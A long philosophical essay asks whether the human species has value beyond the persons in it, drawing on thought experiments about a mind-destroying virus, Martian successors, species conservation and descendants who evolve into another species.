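After the virus, a personist would give humans no more weight than other animals with similar minds. It is harder to say what a modal personist should think, but the first generation is straightforward. Its adults were persons and would still be persons if the virus had missed them, so they qualify as modal persons. This holds even on McMahan's theory of identity, which he uses to exclude most severely impaired infants, because he accepts that a person can survive into a severely impaired condition.

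Kagan's first suggestion is that it matters whether someone belongs to a "person species". On this view, the claim that humans are by nature rational could cover later generations for a time, as his example of the bald lions shows. But after ten thousand generations without reason, it would be hard to insist that the generic human was rational.

McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, gives another reason not to judge individuals by the nature of their kind. Suppose that the doctrine of original sin is true, that all humans deserve hell unless Jesus saves them, and that God accidentally created one woman without original sin. She has never heard of Jesus. If her kind determined what she deserved, she would deserve hell for a sinfulness she lacks. McMahan suspects that people like judging individuals by their kind when it raises the status of impaired humans, but it can lower someone's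 status just as easily. After the virus, judging by kind might count against the one child born immune.

Kagan's considered view avoids this problem because it is based on what each individual could have been. What members of later generations could have been depends on how the virus does its damage. The table shows which humans would be modal persons. The first two columns of answers apply if we are human organisms, and the last applies if we are embodied minds, as McMahan holds.

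| Who lacks reason | Organisms, genes essential | Organisms, genes not essential | Embodied minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who were persons when they fell ill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Children who catch the virus after birth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Children whose brains it damages in the womb, before they are conscious | Yes | Yes | No |
| Children who inherit damaged genes | No | Yes | No |

If the virus never dies out and infects every baby, there will be modal persons for as long as there are humans. If it damages the genes that people pass on, whether a child who inherits the damage is a modal person depends on whether that child could have existed without it.

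Many philosophers' views on this go back to Saul Kripke, who thought the Queen could not have had different parents, because a woman who came from a totally different sperm and egg would have been somebody else. This thesis is called gamete essentialism. Kahn (2025) attacks it in *An Identity Crisis in Philosophy* and quotes DeGrazia as one of its supporters. But even if the thesis is true, it doesn't settle whether a child affected by the virus is a modal person. Suppose the virus enters an egg cell in a woman's ovary and cuts out one gene a month before conception. The child could not have come from another egg, but this egg could have escaped the virus, and then she would have been a person. She fails to be a modal person only if her exact genes are also essential to her.

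Cooper argues in *How Might I Have Been?* that no version of the idea works. If the matter we came from is essential, a man who had eaten a different burger before conceiving a child would have had a different child. If our exact genes are essential, a small change in non-functional DNA would also produce somebody else. Allowing small differences seems more sensible, but they add up. If you could have had one different gene, and the person with that gene could have had another, enough such steps lead to someone completely unlike you. Because identity is transitive, that person would have to be you.

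The virus case is a serious problem for modal personism. If an individual's exact genes are essential to it, humans who inherit the damage count for no more than deer. If an individual could have had slightly different genes, these humans are modal persons, but a long chain of small differences also leads from a deer's genes to a human's, so the deer could have been a person too.

Cooper prefers an alternative, David Lewis's counterpart theory. On this theory, you exist only in the actual world, and it is true that you might have had ginger hair because another possible world contains someone very like you who has it. Resemblance comes in degrees and, unlike identity, is not transitive. A woman may look like her mother, and the mother like the grandmother, without the woman looking much like the grandmother. The theory would suit Kagan, who already holds that modal personhood comes in degrees.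 A child with one damaged gene has a rational counterpart who is very like her, while any rational counterpart of a deer is very different from the deer.

However, if modal personhood depends on closeness, it should fade over time. On Lloyd's account of Kagan's theory, its strength depends on how similar the actual world is to the nearest possible world in which the individual is a person. For a woman who caught the virus last week, that is a world in which she stayed at home. For a girl born a thousand generations later, repairing one gene would probably not be enough, because nobody around her can talk and a child needs years of conversation to become a person. She would need a community with language, and perhaps a history in which the virus never spread. But in that history her ancestors would have married other people, and probably nobody much like her would have been born.

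The same difficulty arises in Lloyd's example, where a whole generation of A-humans is born with a severe mental impairment. Lloyd treats them as strong modal persons because their impairment came from an extremely unlikely coincidence of mutations. But their children would inherit it in the ordinary way, so it would no longer be unlikely.

The illustrative weights are again 0.5 for modal persons and 0.1 for other animals. If 1,000 humans without reason have a lifetime welfare of 20 each, their total is 1,000 × 20 × 0.5 = 10,000 while they are modal persons. Once they are no longer modal persons, the total is 1,000 × 20 × 0.1 = 2,000, the same as for 1,000 equally comfortable deer. The value of the future falls by four fifths, although each generation lives exactly as the previous one did. People who doubted that the cause of an infant's impairment could affect how much her earache matters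 will find this even harder to accept.

Even the higher total doesn't support the view that belonging to Homo sapiens matters, because if the virus struck 1,000 Martians with the same welfare instead, their total would also be 10,000.

### Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing

If humanity were only a set of abilities and achievements, it could continue without any humans. Some writers on extinction accept this. Nick Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Toby Ord would extend the word to any new kinds of moral agent that humans gave rise to. Finneron-Burns prefers to define humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, humanity ends in the Last Man Standing, Stupid Virus and Hell on Earth scenarios. It would also end if machines replaced us, even if they could do everything we do.

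The definition captures many people's sense that the virus and the machines would each bring something to an end. It fits Hell on Earth less well. Suppose a tyranny makes everyone wretched for twenty years, then collapses, and people recover. By the definition, humanity ended and then began again with many of the same people. It seems more natural to say that humanity survived a terrible time. Flourishing then seems to give humanity value rather than to be part of what humanity is. Finneron-Burns draws this distinction herself when she asks what Frick means, but her definition makes flourishing part of humanity.

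The same distinction raises a problem about human bodies. She concludes that on her account it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. Taken literally, this means that v(0,1) equals v(0,0), so ten billion happy Martians with their own music and jokes would be no better than an empty planet. The virus case suggests that v(1,0) is no higher either, so if we set an ordinary human future at 100, all the other futures get 0. The species then adds the full 100 when there are persons and nothing when there are none, which is a much stronger claim than that it adds 10 to what persons are already worth.

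Perhaps she means only that the Martians' existence would not count as the survival of humanity. That follows from her definition, but it leaves open how good their future would be. Similarly, a purist might define a real orchestra as one with wooden instruments. A brass band would not count, but we still would not know why wood matters or whether the band is worth hearing.

Finneron-Burns recognises this problem. She says that anyone who includes human bodies in the definition still has to explain what is so special about them, and she appeals to Bernard Williams for an answer. From the point of view of the cosmos, she says, it would not matter whether humans or some other beings reasoned and made art. But it might matter to us that our own species did, because we feel a kinship with our own kind. (Williams himself rejected the cosmic point of view.)

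The answer does explain how the species could be necessary without being sufficient. A football fan who wants her team to win gets no satisfaction from another team's brilliant victory, and not much from hearing that her own players are healthy but have given up football. Similarly, someone might want humans in particular to keep reasoning and making music, and take little comfort in clever Martians or mindless humans. But the league is no worse off when another team wins. The fan's reason comes from her partiality to her team, and if the appeal to Williams works, it gives us a reason of the same kind.

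Kinship also seems to give us some reason to care whether the mindless humans survive, even though humanity no longer exists by Finneron-Burns's definition. Rescuers at Williams's burning building don't ask how intelligent the people inside are. A woman whose son catches the virus is still his mother, and she will want him, and probably his children, to live and be comfortable.

McMahan thinks sharing a species is a weak tie. He points out that it differs from sharing a culture, because severely impaired humans belong to our species but cannot share our values. After the virus, only ancestry, genes and the capacity to interbreed would connect us to our distant descendants.

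Even if the tie does matter, he argues, it would give Martians no reason to treat severely impaired humans better than animals. The Martians might still treat these humans better out of respect for the human persons who cared about them, much as we take care not to hurt a neighbour's dog. But if the Martians arrived a century after the virus, no human persons would be left to respect, and the surviving humans could not act on reasons. Only people who lived before the virus, or who remembered that time, could have had kinship as a reason to want the species to continue.

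## Whether a species can have value of its own

Many people would be sorry to see the white rhinoceros die out, and not only because they pity the last few animals. They have no tie to it like a mother's to her son, but they seem to think the species is worth keeping for its own sake. If they are right, *Homo sapiens* might be worth keeping for the same reason, and a Martian could appreciate that reason as well as we can.

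### More rhinos or more generations

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues against this thought. Every species eventually dies out, so anyone who wants to save one must think that later extinction is better than earlier. Lenman asks why that should be so from an impersonal point of view. If the existence of white rhinos is good for its own sake, presumably more of them are better than fewer. But we could have more rhinos at one time instead of more generations. A reserve might keep 20,000 for one century or 10,000 for two, and if the animals live equally long, the same number will have lived either way. The value of the species would then give us no reason to prefer the second plan. Nor would it give us a reason to prefer ten generations of a billion people to one generation of ten billion.

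White rhinos have existed, and nothing that happens next year can change that. So if a defender of the species says the good is simply that white rhinos exist at some time in the history of the world, however many there are, that good is already safe.

People want successors who will remember them and their work, and Lenman thinks this desire can be a central and virtuous part of a life. He denies only that concern about extinction reflects a value that can be recognized from an impersonal standpoint. Cholbi sums up Lenman's position as the view that extinction can seem bad only from a "generation-centered perspective".

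Frick replies that Lenman assumes we should respond to something valuable by producing as much of it as possible. People don't value most things that way. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon pointed out that someone who betrayed one friend to make several new ones would not be showing how much they valued friendship. A species survives only if new members replace the old, so Frick thinks that people who value a species will want its "ongoing instantiation", meaning that it continues to have members. Doubling its population this century would not help it continue, except perhaps as insurance against disease. Similarly, someone who loves the Welsh language would probably rather it lasted another thousand years than gained ten million speakers for a decade and then vanished.

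This is a good answer to Lenman, but it doesn't show what has the value. Each of us is a member of *Homo sapiens*, a primate and a person, and Martian successors would continue only the last of these. Clifton considers the idea that rational activity must go on. According to the abstract that Queen's University published, he finds that it faces a more robust form of an objection to utilitarianism, which is that we have reason to make existing people rational but not to create new rational people. Parents should send their daughter to school, but they needn't have a daughter so that somebody can go to school. This objection has less force against Frick if the thing he wants to preserve already exists and would otherwise be lost. It would have to be something more particular than reasoning in general, and the species is an obvious candidate.

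### Species with no use and no beauty

Environmental philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether species matter apart from their members and their usefulness. In 1973 Richard Sylvan imagined the last man on Earth painlessly destroying every animal and plant he can find. No human will ever be worse off, but Sylvan thought the man does wrong. The example doesn't isolate the value of species, because the man also kills many individuals. If he instead put a contraceptive in the tigers' water, they would live out their lives in comfort but leave no cubs. If that is still wrong, it is harder to explain why by what he does to any individual tiger.

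Holmes Rolston, whom Frick cites, is the best-known defender of species in this debate. Rolston (1985), in *Duties to endangered species*, describes a species as a dynamic form of life that each individual inherits, embodies and passes on. Rolston (1995), an encyclopedia article with the same title, reviews the more familiar reasons for saving species and finds them incomplete. Wild plants may yield medicines and new crops. Species help hold ecosystems together, and losing enough of them would endanger people. They also hold information about the history of life that we have not yet studied. These are good reasons, but they only give us duties to ourselves or to other people.

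These reasons also don't cover every species. Beggar's-ticks are weeds whose seeds stick to clothing, and one rare species, the tidal shore beggar's-tick, looks much like the common ones and is unlikely to be a rivet or a resource. Rolston admits that, as far as human interests go, its extinction might be good riddance. *Endangered Species and Intrinsic Value*, a review of a book by the philosopher Ian Smith, describes the chub, an endangered fish of the Colorado River, as quite ugly and of no appreciable usefulness, so anyone who thinks we should save it needs a reason other than human interests.

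One such reason is that destroying species carelessly is a kind of vandalism, which degrades the vandal. Rolston replies that destroying a worthless thing degrades no one, so this explanation already assumes that the species has some worth. He locates that worth in the lineage. An animal lives for a few years, while its kind can last for millions, and he holds that the kind matters more than the individual. He suggests that a species defends itself by reproducing, which resists extinction as an organism resists death.

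That last comparison is doubtful. When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs that other males fathered. This helps the killers leave more offspring but does nothing for lions as a species. Individual organisms have goals, at least in a limited biological sense, but a species seems to have none beyond those of its members. A species can still be remarkable, as a river or mountain can, and Rolston compares species to both.

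Rolston calls the value of species intrinsic, by which he means that they have it whether or not anyone values them. His reasons are largely about a long history in a changing environment, so they support final value more clearly than intrinsic value in the narrower sense. (A lineage's past might itself be internal to it, if a species is a historical individual and not a kind.)

### Whether the tigers have all the beauty

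Russow (1981) argues in *Why Do Species Matter?* that species as such have no value of their own. People compare the loss of the bald eagle to the loss of the Grand Canyon or a great painting. Russow agrees that something beautiful would be lost, but she thinks the beauty belongs to individual animals. We admire the grace of the Bengal tigers we come across, she says, not the grace of *Panthera tigris*. In her view, endangered animals seem especially precious because we have so few chances to see them.

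Taxonomists once merged the Baltimore oriole and Bullock's oriole into a single species. This reduced the number of recognized species by one, but birdwatchers lost nothing. If species had value in themselves, it would be strange for the change to matter so little. Rolston could answer that the taxonomists had only corrected their classification, and that the number of species in nature had stayed the same.

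Jay Odenbaugh and Levi Tenen raise two objections to Russow in *Appreciating the Forest from the Trees* (Blog of the APA, 2023). The first is that the chance of seeing an endangered animal can't fully explain its special value. In their example, wolverines are abundant but elusive. Even if we were as unlikely to see a wolverine as some endangered animal, the endangered one would still seem to have a special value. They also argue that groups can have beauty that their members lack, as a melody or a flock of starlings does. Nobody can see a whole species at once, but the same is true of the Moon. On their account, we appreciate a species by watching its members court, feed and raise their young as parts of a larger pattern. When few are left, each plays a larger part, and seeing one is like hearing the last notes of a performance.

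They are probably right about groups, but it is less clear that they have identified the value of the species. We can watch a murmuration of starlings in one place on one evening, but a species is spread across continents and centuries, so we know about most of its pattern without seeing it. Perhaps knowing about it is enough, as it is for people who find evolution beautiful. But the beggar's-tick shares most of its pattern with more common relatives, which would still display it if the beggar's-tick went extinct.

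In *The Ethics of Species*, Sandler (2012) denies that species have objective value but allows that they can have final value because people value them. He defines a species as a group of biologically related organisms with a shared form of life, including how they feed, move and reproduce. A species has "preference value" if people prefer that it exists. It has "integral value" if someone values it because of their worldview, as a woman might if she believes that God made every kind of creature and saw that it was good. This account avoids Rolston's more contentious claims, but it implies that the beggar's-tick has hardly any value if hardly anyone cares about it.

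Sandler thinks that species are not sacred and that it is sometimes permissible to alter them or let them disappear. He devotes a chapter to *Homo sapiens* and makes no exception for it. Our form of life matters a great deal to how human beings can flourish, but the biological category gives nobody a special moral status. *Homo sapiens* presumably has enormous preference value at the moment, since billions of people want it to continue. However, that value comes from those people's preference, which Martians who had never met us might not share.

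### One share among millions

None of these grounds gives the survival of *Homo sapiens* the importance that people usually attach to it. Humans are useful to dogs and wheat, but Martians could feed the dogs and grow the wheat. Human beings are beautiful, but a few thousand of us on an island would preserve the look of the species. A city seen from the air at night is beautiful too, but Martians might build finer ones. Rarity gives even less support, since there are billions of us. If being rare made a species more valuable, we could increase the value of ours by reducing its numbers. Rarity seems to make protecting a species more urgent without making the species itself more valuable.

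The remaining argument is Rolston's, that each species has value because it is a distinct historical form of life. *Homo sapiens* is one, but so are millions of other species. Rolston reports that the United States alone lost at least 500 species, subspecies and varieties of animals between 1600 and the 1990s. Most people have never heard of any of them. If our species counts the same as those, then, leaving aside the persons in it, its loss would be about as bad as one more of those losses.

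Species need not all count equally. Rolston mentions the idea that two species from different orders represent more biodiversity than two from the same genus. A ranking by distinctiveness would place the aardvark, the only living species in its order, well above *Homo sapiens*, which is the only living species in its genus but has close relatives in the chimpanzees.

Rolston's view might even favour our disappearance. He thinks the process that forms species matters more than any one of its products, and he estimates the rate of species loss in America at about fifty times the natural rate. If humans kept destroying species at that rate, our extinction would end one species and save many. A fair comparison excludes this effect by assuming that the Martians have the same habits as us, but the effect shows that the value of species as such is far from what people have in mind when they hope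 humanity will survive.

Sylvan's case gives the same result when we change the characters. The last person on Earth is a Martian, and the Stupid Virus long ago turned the remaining humans into grazing animals that cannot speak. She can put the contraceptive in the humans' water or in the tigers' water. Many people will feel that she shouldn't do either without a reason. It is hard to see why she should think it worse to give it to the humans, unless she knows what their ancestors did.

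When Frick explains what is special about humanity, he points to capacities such as talking, reasoning, painting and working out the age of the universe. These distinguish us from aardvarks, but Martians could have them too. Anyone who says that *Homo sapiens* has great final value therefore faces a dilemma. If the value comes from being a species, it is small, and if it comes from reason, language and art, persons of other species can have it too.

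Human art is shaped by our hands, long childhoods, jealous love affairs and fear of death, and Martians with other bodies would write different songs. Equally good Martian art could not replace it, just as equally good Finnish poetry could not replace Hungarian poetry. But Martian art would be irreplaceable for the same reason. If Martians replace us, the world loses the human way of being a person and gains the Martian way. Variety falls only if the Martians would have existed anyway, for instance on their own planet. In that case human extinction reduces two kinds of person to one, and the loss would be just as great if they died out and we survived.

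### Cherishing what already exists

G. A. Cohen's argument for conserving valuable things offers a better escape, because it doesn't require humans to have anything that Martians lack. In *Rescuing Conservatism*, Cohen argues that we often have reason to keep a valuable thing even when we could exchange it for something somewhat more valuable. A collector who would burn a painting to get one that was two per cent better values only the beauty the painting contains, not the painting itself. Cohen defends a bias in favour of valuable things that already exist, though a large enough gain can justify replacing them.

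The argument exposes a gap in the second half of the dilemma. Reason and art may explain why humanity is valuable, and Martians may have both, but it doesn't follow that Martians would do just as well. Two friends can be equally kind and funny, but if one dies, the other doesn't make up for the loss. We love a particular thing even when others share the qualities that make it worth loving.

But Cohen's argument applies to whatever has the value, and that may not be the biological species. His example was All Souls, his Oxford college, which has replaced all its members many times and would presumably still be All Souls if it elected a non-human. If the valuable thing is a tradition of argument, music and science, it might also survive the replacement of humans by another species, as long as the newcomers learned it from humans. If the valuable things are individual people, Cohen gives us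 reason to keep them alive, but everyone now living will be dead in a little over a century whichever species comes next.

*Homo sapiens* may have value as a species because of its history. It is the lineage that wrote the first poems on Earth and walked on the Moon. People similarly keep Beethoven's piano because of its past, although a modern one sounds better. Visiting Martians could not acquire our species' history, just as a new piano could not acquire the history of Beethoven's. This would explain why *Homo sapiens* matters more than the aardvark without relying on capacities that persons of other species could share. The species would have final value, meaning value for its own sake, because of its relation to past events. This is probably the strongest case for the species. Still, people who treasure the piano would not usually let a stranger die to save it, and people born in the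 year 3000 will have had no part in the 1969 Moon landing.

Cohen's reason favours whichever valuable thing already exists, so it also depends on when someone has to choose. While humans exist, a Martian visitor has reason not to want them replaced, even by Martians. If Martians had settled the Earth and humans had never evolved, a human visitor would have the same reason to leave the Martians alone. Before either species existed, there would be no such reason to prefer one to the other. Cohen's reason differs from loyalty because outsiders can share it, but it doesn't always make v(1,1) greater than v(0,1).

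### The price of survival

Cohen allows large gains to justify replacement, so anyone who accepts his argument has to ask how large they must be. Fanciullo raises a similar question against every additional value view by comparing two futures. In one, humanity ends without anyone dying early, and the last generation is gone by about 2200. In the other, people go on being born indefinitely.

If all the future lives would be miserable, extinction is clearly better, and nobody Fanciullo discusses holds that humanity's value could outweigh endless misery. If all the lives would be slightly good, and so barely worth living, survival is better. If they would all be slightly bad, he expects believers in additional value to prefer extinction again. He then starts with the slightly good lives and makes them slightly bad one at a time. At some point in this sequence, survival stops being better than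 extinction.

Suppose there would be 1,000 future lives, each worth +1 or −1, and extinction is worth 0. The last two columns show the value of the future if humanity's survival adds 1 or 100 to the total welfare.

| Slightly good lives | Slightly bad lives | Total welfare | Survival adds 1 | Survival adds 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,001 | 1,100 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
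| 499 | 501 | −2 | −1 | 98 |
| 450 | 550 | −100 | −99 | 0 |
| 449 | 551 | −102 | −101 | −2 |
| 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 | −999 | −900 |

If survival adds only 1, it changes the verdict only in the second row. Fanciullo says humanity's final value would then amount to just the difference between one person's life being barely bad and barely good. If survival adds 100, we should prefer it to extinction even when there are 549 bad lives and only 451 good ones. We would also need a reason to set the threshold at 550 bad lives rather than 530 or 700, and Fanciullo doubts there is a principled one.

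Fanciullo considers whether the values might be too different for exact comparison. Parfit thought that neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, and that one more good paper wouldn't have made Einstein the greater, so they weren't exactly equal either. Extinction and survival with slightly negative welfare might be "imprecisely equal" in this way. But if a future in which every life is slightly bad is definitely worse than extinction, there must be a first point at which survival is worse than extinction rather than imprecisely equal to it, and Fanciullo thinks any choice of point would be just as arbitrary.

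This part of the argument is weaker than it looks. Nobody can say in a principled way how many mild headaches are as bad as losing a leg, or how much inconvenience would justify breaking a promise, but we don't infer that legs and promises are worthless. On the welfare aggregation view, we also need some way of weighing pains against pleasures before we can call a life barely worth living. Fanciullo admits he has shown only that we can't tell what additional value views imply, not that they are false. His demand for a figure is still fair, because without one "the species has value" could mean almost anything.

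The demand is harder to meet when the alternative to human survival is a future of happier successors. Suppose that ten billion humans would each live 80 good years, or that the same number of Martians would instead live slightly better lives. The table shows how much value the human species must have to make up for the difference, measured in whole human lives.

| Extra good time for each Martian | Value the species needs, in 80-year human lives |
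|---|---|
| One hour | about 14,000 |
| One day | about 342,000 |
| One year | 125 million |
| Ten years | 1.25 billion |

The top row comes from dividing ten billion hours by the roughly 701,000 hours in 80 years. These figures are for a single generation. Over a hundred generations, the species would need a hundred times as much value to outweigh the gain, so Frick's supporters will probably want its value to grow with each century it lasts. Someone who says that the species matters, but less than the lives of 14,000 people, has to welcome our replacement if each of our successors gets one extra pleasant hour. If they think even an extra year each would not be enough, they must value the species at more than 125 million lives in every generation.

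A conditional view can avoid Fanciullo's first problem. Suppose the species adds 1,000 to the value of a future, but only when total welfare isn't negative. This changes the comparison with an empty planet only when welfare is exactly zero, because good lives already favour survival and the extra value disappears when lives are bad on balance. But the extra value isn't tiny, and its size shows when humans are compared with successors. A human future with a welfare of 50,000 would be worth 51,000, so it would be better than any Martian future with a welfare below 51,000.

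The value of the future still drops awkwardly, from 1,000 to −2, when one life turns from slightly good to slightly bad and takes total welfare from 0 to −2. *Human extinction and conditional value* describes many conditional views, with different advantages and disadvantages. One way to remove the drop is to let the species' value rise gradually with the welfare of its members, say by 2 per cent of any positive total. The species' value is then 1,000 when total welfare is 50,000 and nothing when it is zero. But an extra hour of happiness then adds 2 per cent more value to the world if a human enjoys it than if a Martian does. A defender of this view can say that the bonus belongs to the species and not to the person, but in the calculation it looks just like the unequal weighting of interests that Singer calls speciesism.

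## Descendants who are no longer Homo sapiens

Our successors could also be our own descendants rather than strangers like the Martians. Every child might resemble its parents as closely as children do now, even though the last generation could not have had children with the first. This might happen very slowly through evolution, or faster if people altered their children's genes. In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal predicted that technology might split humanity into separate species. One part would perfect ordinary human life while the other went "groping unsteadily beyond it" (quoted in Blackford, 2021, *Destiny and Desire*).

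Extinction by transformation into another species need not kill anyone early or leave anyone childless. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves says that human extinction in the next century or two would plausibly be a catastrophe both from a point of view with special concern for humans and from an impartial one. If persons with good lives follow us without a break, most of the impartial case for calling extinction a catastrophe disappears, and any loss that remains must come from the change of species.

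### Where each definition puts the end

Biologists have over twenty prominent definitions of "species", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The most common, the biological species concept, defines a species as one or more populations whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. This works well for animals that live at the same time. To apply it across time, we have to imagine couples who could never meet, such as a woman alive today and a man born 200,000 years from now.

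Populations at opposite ends of a chain may also be unable to interbreed, even if each can interbreed with its neighbours. Populations of the salamander *Ensatina* form a ring around California's Central Valley. Neighbouring populations interbreed around most of the ring, but where its two ends meet in the south, they rarely do. A line of descent could follow the same pattern over time, with each generation able to interbreed with the next but the latest unable to interbreed with the earliest, even if they could meet.

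Other definitions go by ancestry. In one version, associated with the entomologist Willi Hennig, a species begins when a lineage splits and lasts until the lineage splits again or dies out. Our descendants will therefore still be *Homo sapiens* however much they change, as long as they remain one population. But if settlers on Mars eventually form a species of their own, *Homo sapiens* ends at the split, even if the people who stayed on Earth are exactly like us.

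Palaeontologists often have a series of fossils that shows no sign of the lineage splitting. They divide such a lineage into segments and decide how different the bones must look before a segment gets a new species name.

| Definition | One population that slowly changes | A split, with no change on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Interbreeding | Ends when descendants could no longer breed with us | Continues on Earth |
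| Ancestry (Hennig) | Never ends | Ends at the split |
| Segments of a lineage | Ends when their form has changed enough | Continues on Earth |

Someone who gives the species a value of 10 has to say which row's definition they mean. Hennig's definition, under which a species ends when it splits in two, is useful for drawing evolutionary trees. But nobody on Earth would feel that a tenth of anything they valued had been lost because some colonists stopped having children with people from Earth.

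Philosophers also disagree about whether a species is a natural kind, like gold, or a particular thing with a history, like a family. The best argument for the special value of *Homo sapiens* appealed to its history, which Martians could not acquire. Our descendants would inherit that history whatever biologists called them, so people who value the species for its past have little reason to regret a gradual transformation.

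### Eight thousand generations

Blackford puts the age of *Homo sapiens* at roughly 200,000 to 300,000 years. At 25 years a generation, the lower figure is 8,000 generations. Suppose the line continues for another 8,000, each generation differs genetically from its parents by 1 unit, always in the same direction, and a couple can have fertile children if they differ by at most 6,000 units. The genetic figures are invented, and real evolution has probably been slower, since our ancestors had children with Neanderthals. Deliberate modification could be much faster.

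If we call the people alive today generation 0 and assume that change happened at the same pace in the past, the point at which *Homo sapiens* ends depends on which generation we choose as the standard.

| Standard of comparison | Last generation that could breed with them |
|---|---|
| People of 50,000 years ago (generation −2,000) | 4,000 |
| People alive today (generation 0) | 6,000 |
| People born 25,000 years from now (generation 1,000) | 7,000 |

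Everyone in the left-hand column is *Homo sapiens* by today's standard, yet the three answers span 75,000 years.

Suppose the persons in each generation are worth 100 and the human species adds 10. If we take ourselves as the standard, the 10 disappears between generations 6,000 and 6,001. But the babies of generation 6,001 look like their parents, learn the same songs and could grow up to marry any of their parents' friends. It is very hard to believe that the world lost 10 in value when they were born.

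The loss could instead be gradual. If the 10 is lost evenly over 8,000 generations, each generation loses 0.00125, which nobody would notice. This is more believable, but it leaves out what is gained. If the human way of being a person is worth 10, the way of generation 8,000 is presumably worth something too, and its ancestors have been gradually acquiring it. If it is also worth 10, generation 4,000 has 5 of the old value and 5 of the new, and the total stays at 110 throughout.

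Anyone who sees a net loss in this change must believe either that our form of life is better than our descendants' or, like Cohen, that existing valuable things have a claim that possible replacements lack. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that people who want to conserve humanity will naturally define it by mental and physical similarity to people now, and will exclude descendants who become radically alien. That gives them a reason to resist the change. But generation 4,000 would have the same reason to conserve its own half-changed form, and so to refuse an offer to turn its children back into people like us.

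Our distant ancestors also belonged to other species. Falao (2016), in *From Humanity to Posthumanity*, asks how we know that the present stage of this lineage is the one to preserve. Hardly anyone grieves that an earlier species of *Homo* evolved into ours. The comparison is imperfect, because that change may have brought richer minds as well as a new species, and because we are the ones who benefited. Generation 8,000 might likewise not grieve that our species evolved into theirs.

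### What the missing line proves

Generations 0 and 8,000 can differ enormously even though no neighbouring generations do. Latin changed into French in this way, with children in every generation able to understand their parents. The absence of a first French speaker doesn't show that the two languages are the same, or that nothing was lost when people stopped speaking Latin at home.

Finneron-Burns is too quick with a related argument. She compares asking how many humans make up humanity to asking how many grains of sand make a heap, and takes the lack of a clear answer as evidence that defining humanity as all human beings isn't very useful. But heaps exist even though no exact number of grains makes one. Her own definition also includes reason, culture and flourishing, none of which has an exact threshold.

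If the lack of a sharp boundary showed that species can't matter, it would also show that personhood can't matter. There was probably no first person among our ancestors, someone fully self-conscious whose parents had no self-consciousness. Personists should therefore be especially careful with this argument.

Because no sharp line separates *Homo sapiens* from its descendants, a large change in value cannot occur at a point that biologists could have put somewhere else. If being *Homo sapiens* is worth something, that value must either fade as the species does or depend on some further fact that marks a real break. There may also be no generation to blame for the loss, since parents in every generation can truthfully say that their children are as human as they are. This would make the loss difficult to prevent even if everyone agreed that it was a loss.

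### Descendants whom Bostrom and Ord would include

Bostrom denies that the biological concept of species corresponds to what we have reason to value. If our descendants evolved or modified themselves until they could no longer interbreed with us, he writes, this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe". It might even be very desirable, depending on what they became. In his view, we should judge such descendants by what their lives are like rather than by whether they could interbreed with us.

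Ord gives a reason for including any new moral agents we give rise to. He says that humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons, and that if we fail, the push towards what is best or just will vanish from the world.

The two definitions disagree about some cases. Suppose we died out and octopuses evolved intelligence and a capacity for morality 50 million years later. They would count as humanity under Bostrom's definition because they would be intelligent life that originated on Earth, but not under Ord's, because we did not give rise to them. Descendants of ours who were brilliant but incapable of morality would count under Bostrom's definition and presumably not under Ord's. But Ord's reason also applies to beings his definition excludes, since moral octopuses would keep up the push towards justice as well as moral descendants would.

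At the end of his paper, Frick asks what the survival of humanity means. His example of generations who know nothing of one another suggests that he thinks the survival of the species is not enough, but he does not say whether it is necessary.

In a footnote, Finneron-Burns considers humans evolving into another species of *Homo*. She presumes that most scholars of existential risk would see nothing particularly bad in this, and takes it as a further sign that people don't care about the species itself. This is awkward for her definition, which requires human bodies and which she defends by appealing to our kinship with our own species. If a slightly different body is enough to end humanity, then those scholars would see nothing particularly bad in the end of humanity. She could reply that descendants are kin, but then kinship would no longer be limited to our species.

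She also says that, because of how evolution works, the new species would probably have higher capacities than ours. That doesn't follow, because natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and Finneron-Burns herself describes a future in which humans evolve to be very numerous and unintelligent. Bostrom's qualification, "depending on what we changed into", applies to evolution as much as to engineering.

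Descendants in the genus *Homo* would still be human in the strict sense of the word, but people might not feel much loyalty to them. Horta, a philosopher who writes about speciesism, thinks many speciesists would surely discriminate against *Homo erectus* and *Homo habilis* if those species had survived.

Mogensen also describes an approach that looks at how the change happened. Perhaps we care about the values that will govern the future, and should count descendants as human if we could approve of each change from us to them. They could become as alien as they liked, provided they changed for the right reasons. Suppose two lines of descent arrive at the same final generation. In one, people argued over every change and adopted those they found good. In the other, a government secretly bred its subjects to be docile for a thousand years, and all the other changes followed from that. On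 this approach, only the first line might count as the survival of humanity, although a biologist would put both final generations in the same species.

### Agar on what humans value

The philosopher Nicholas Agar gives the most developed argument that such a transformation could be a loss. He accepts moderate enhancement, which improves people to levels within or near what is now possible for humans, but rejects radical enhancement, which goes far beyond those levels. In *Humanity's End* (2010), his examples of current human limits include Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed and Jeanne Calment's lifespan of 122 years.

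Agar's argument rests on what he calls species-relativism, the view that members of one species may properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011) adds the missing premises that humans should do what promotes or honours their values, and that radical enhancement may create beings of another species, whose experiences and ways of living may lack value for us. The conclusion is that we should not pursue radical enhancement.

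Chess is one of Agar's examples, according to the review of *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov, could evaluate 200 million positions a second. A player with an equally powerful chip in her brain might beat Deep Blue, but she would miss the experience of developing her talent over the years. Agar thinks chess would lose its point if everyone had such a chip.

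He also uses the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over sleeping people. The victims keep their memories, lose the capacity for love and ambition, and find life much better that way. Their contentment is poor evidence that they have lost nothing, because the change altered the standards by which they judge. The same caution applies to generation 8,000, whose members might sincerely tell us that they miss nothing. (It applies to us as well, when we congratulate ourselves on not being *Homo erectus*.)

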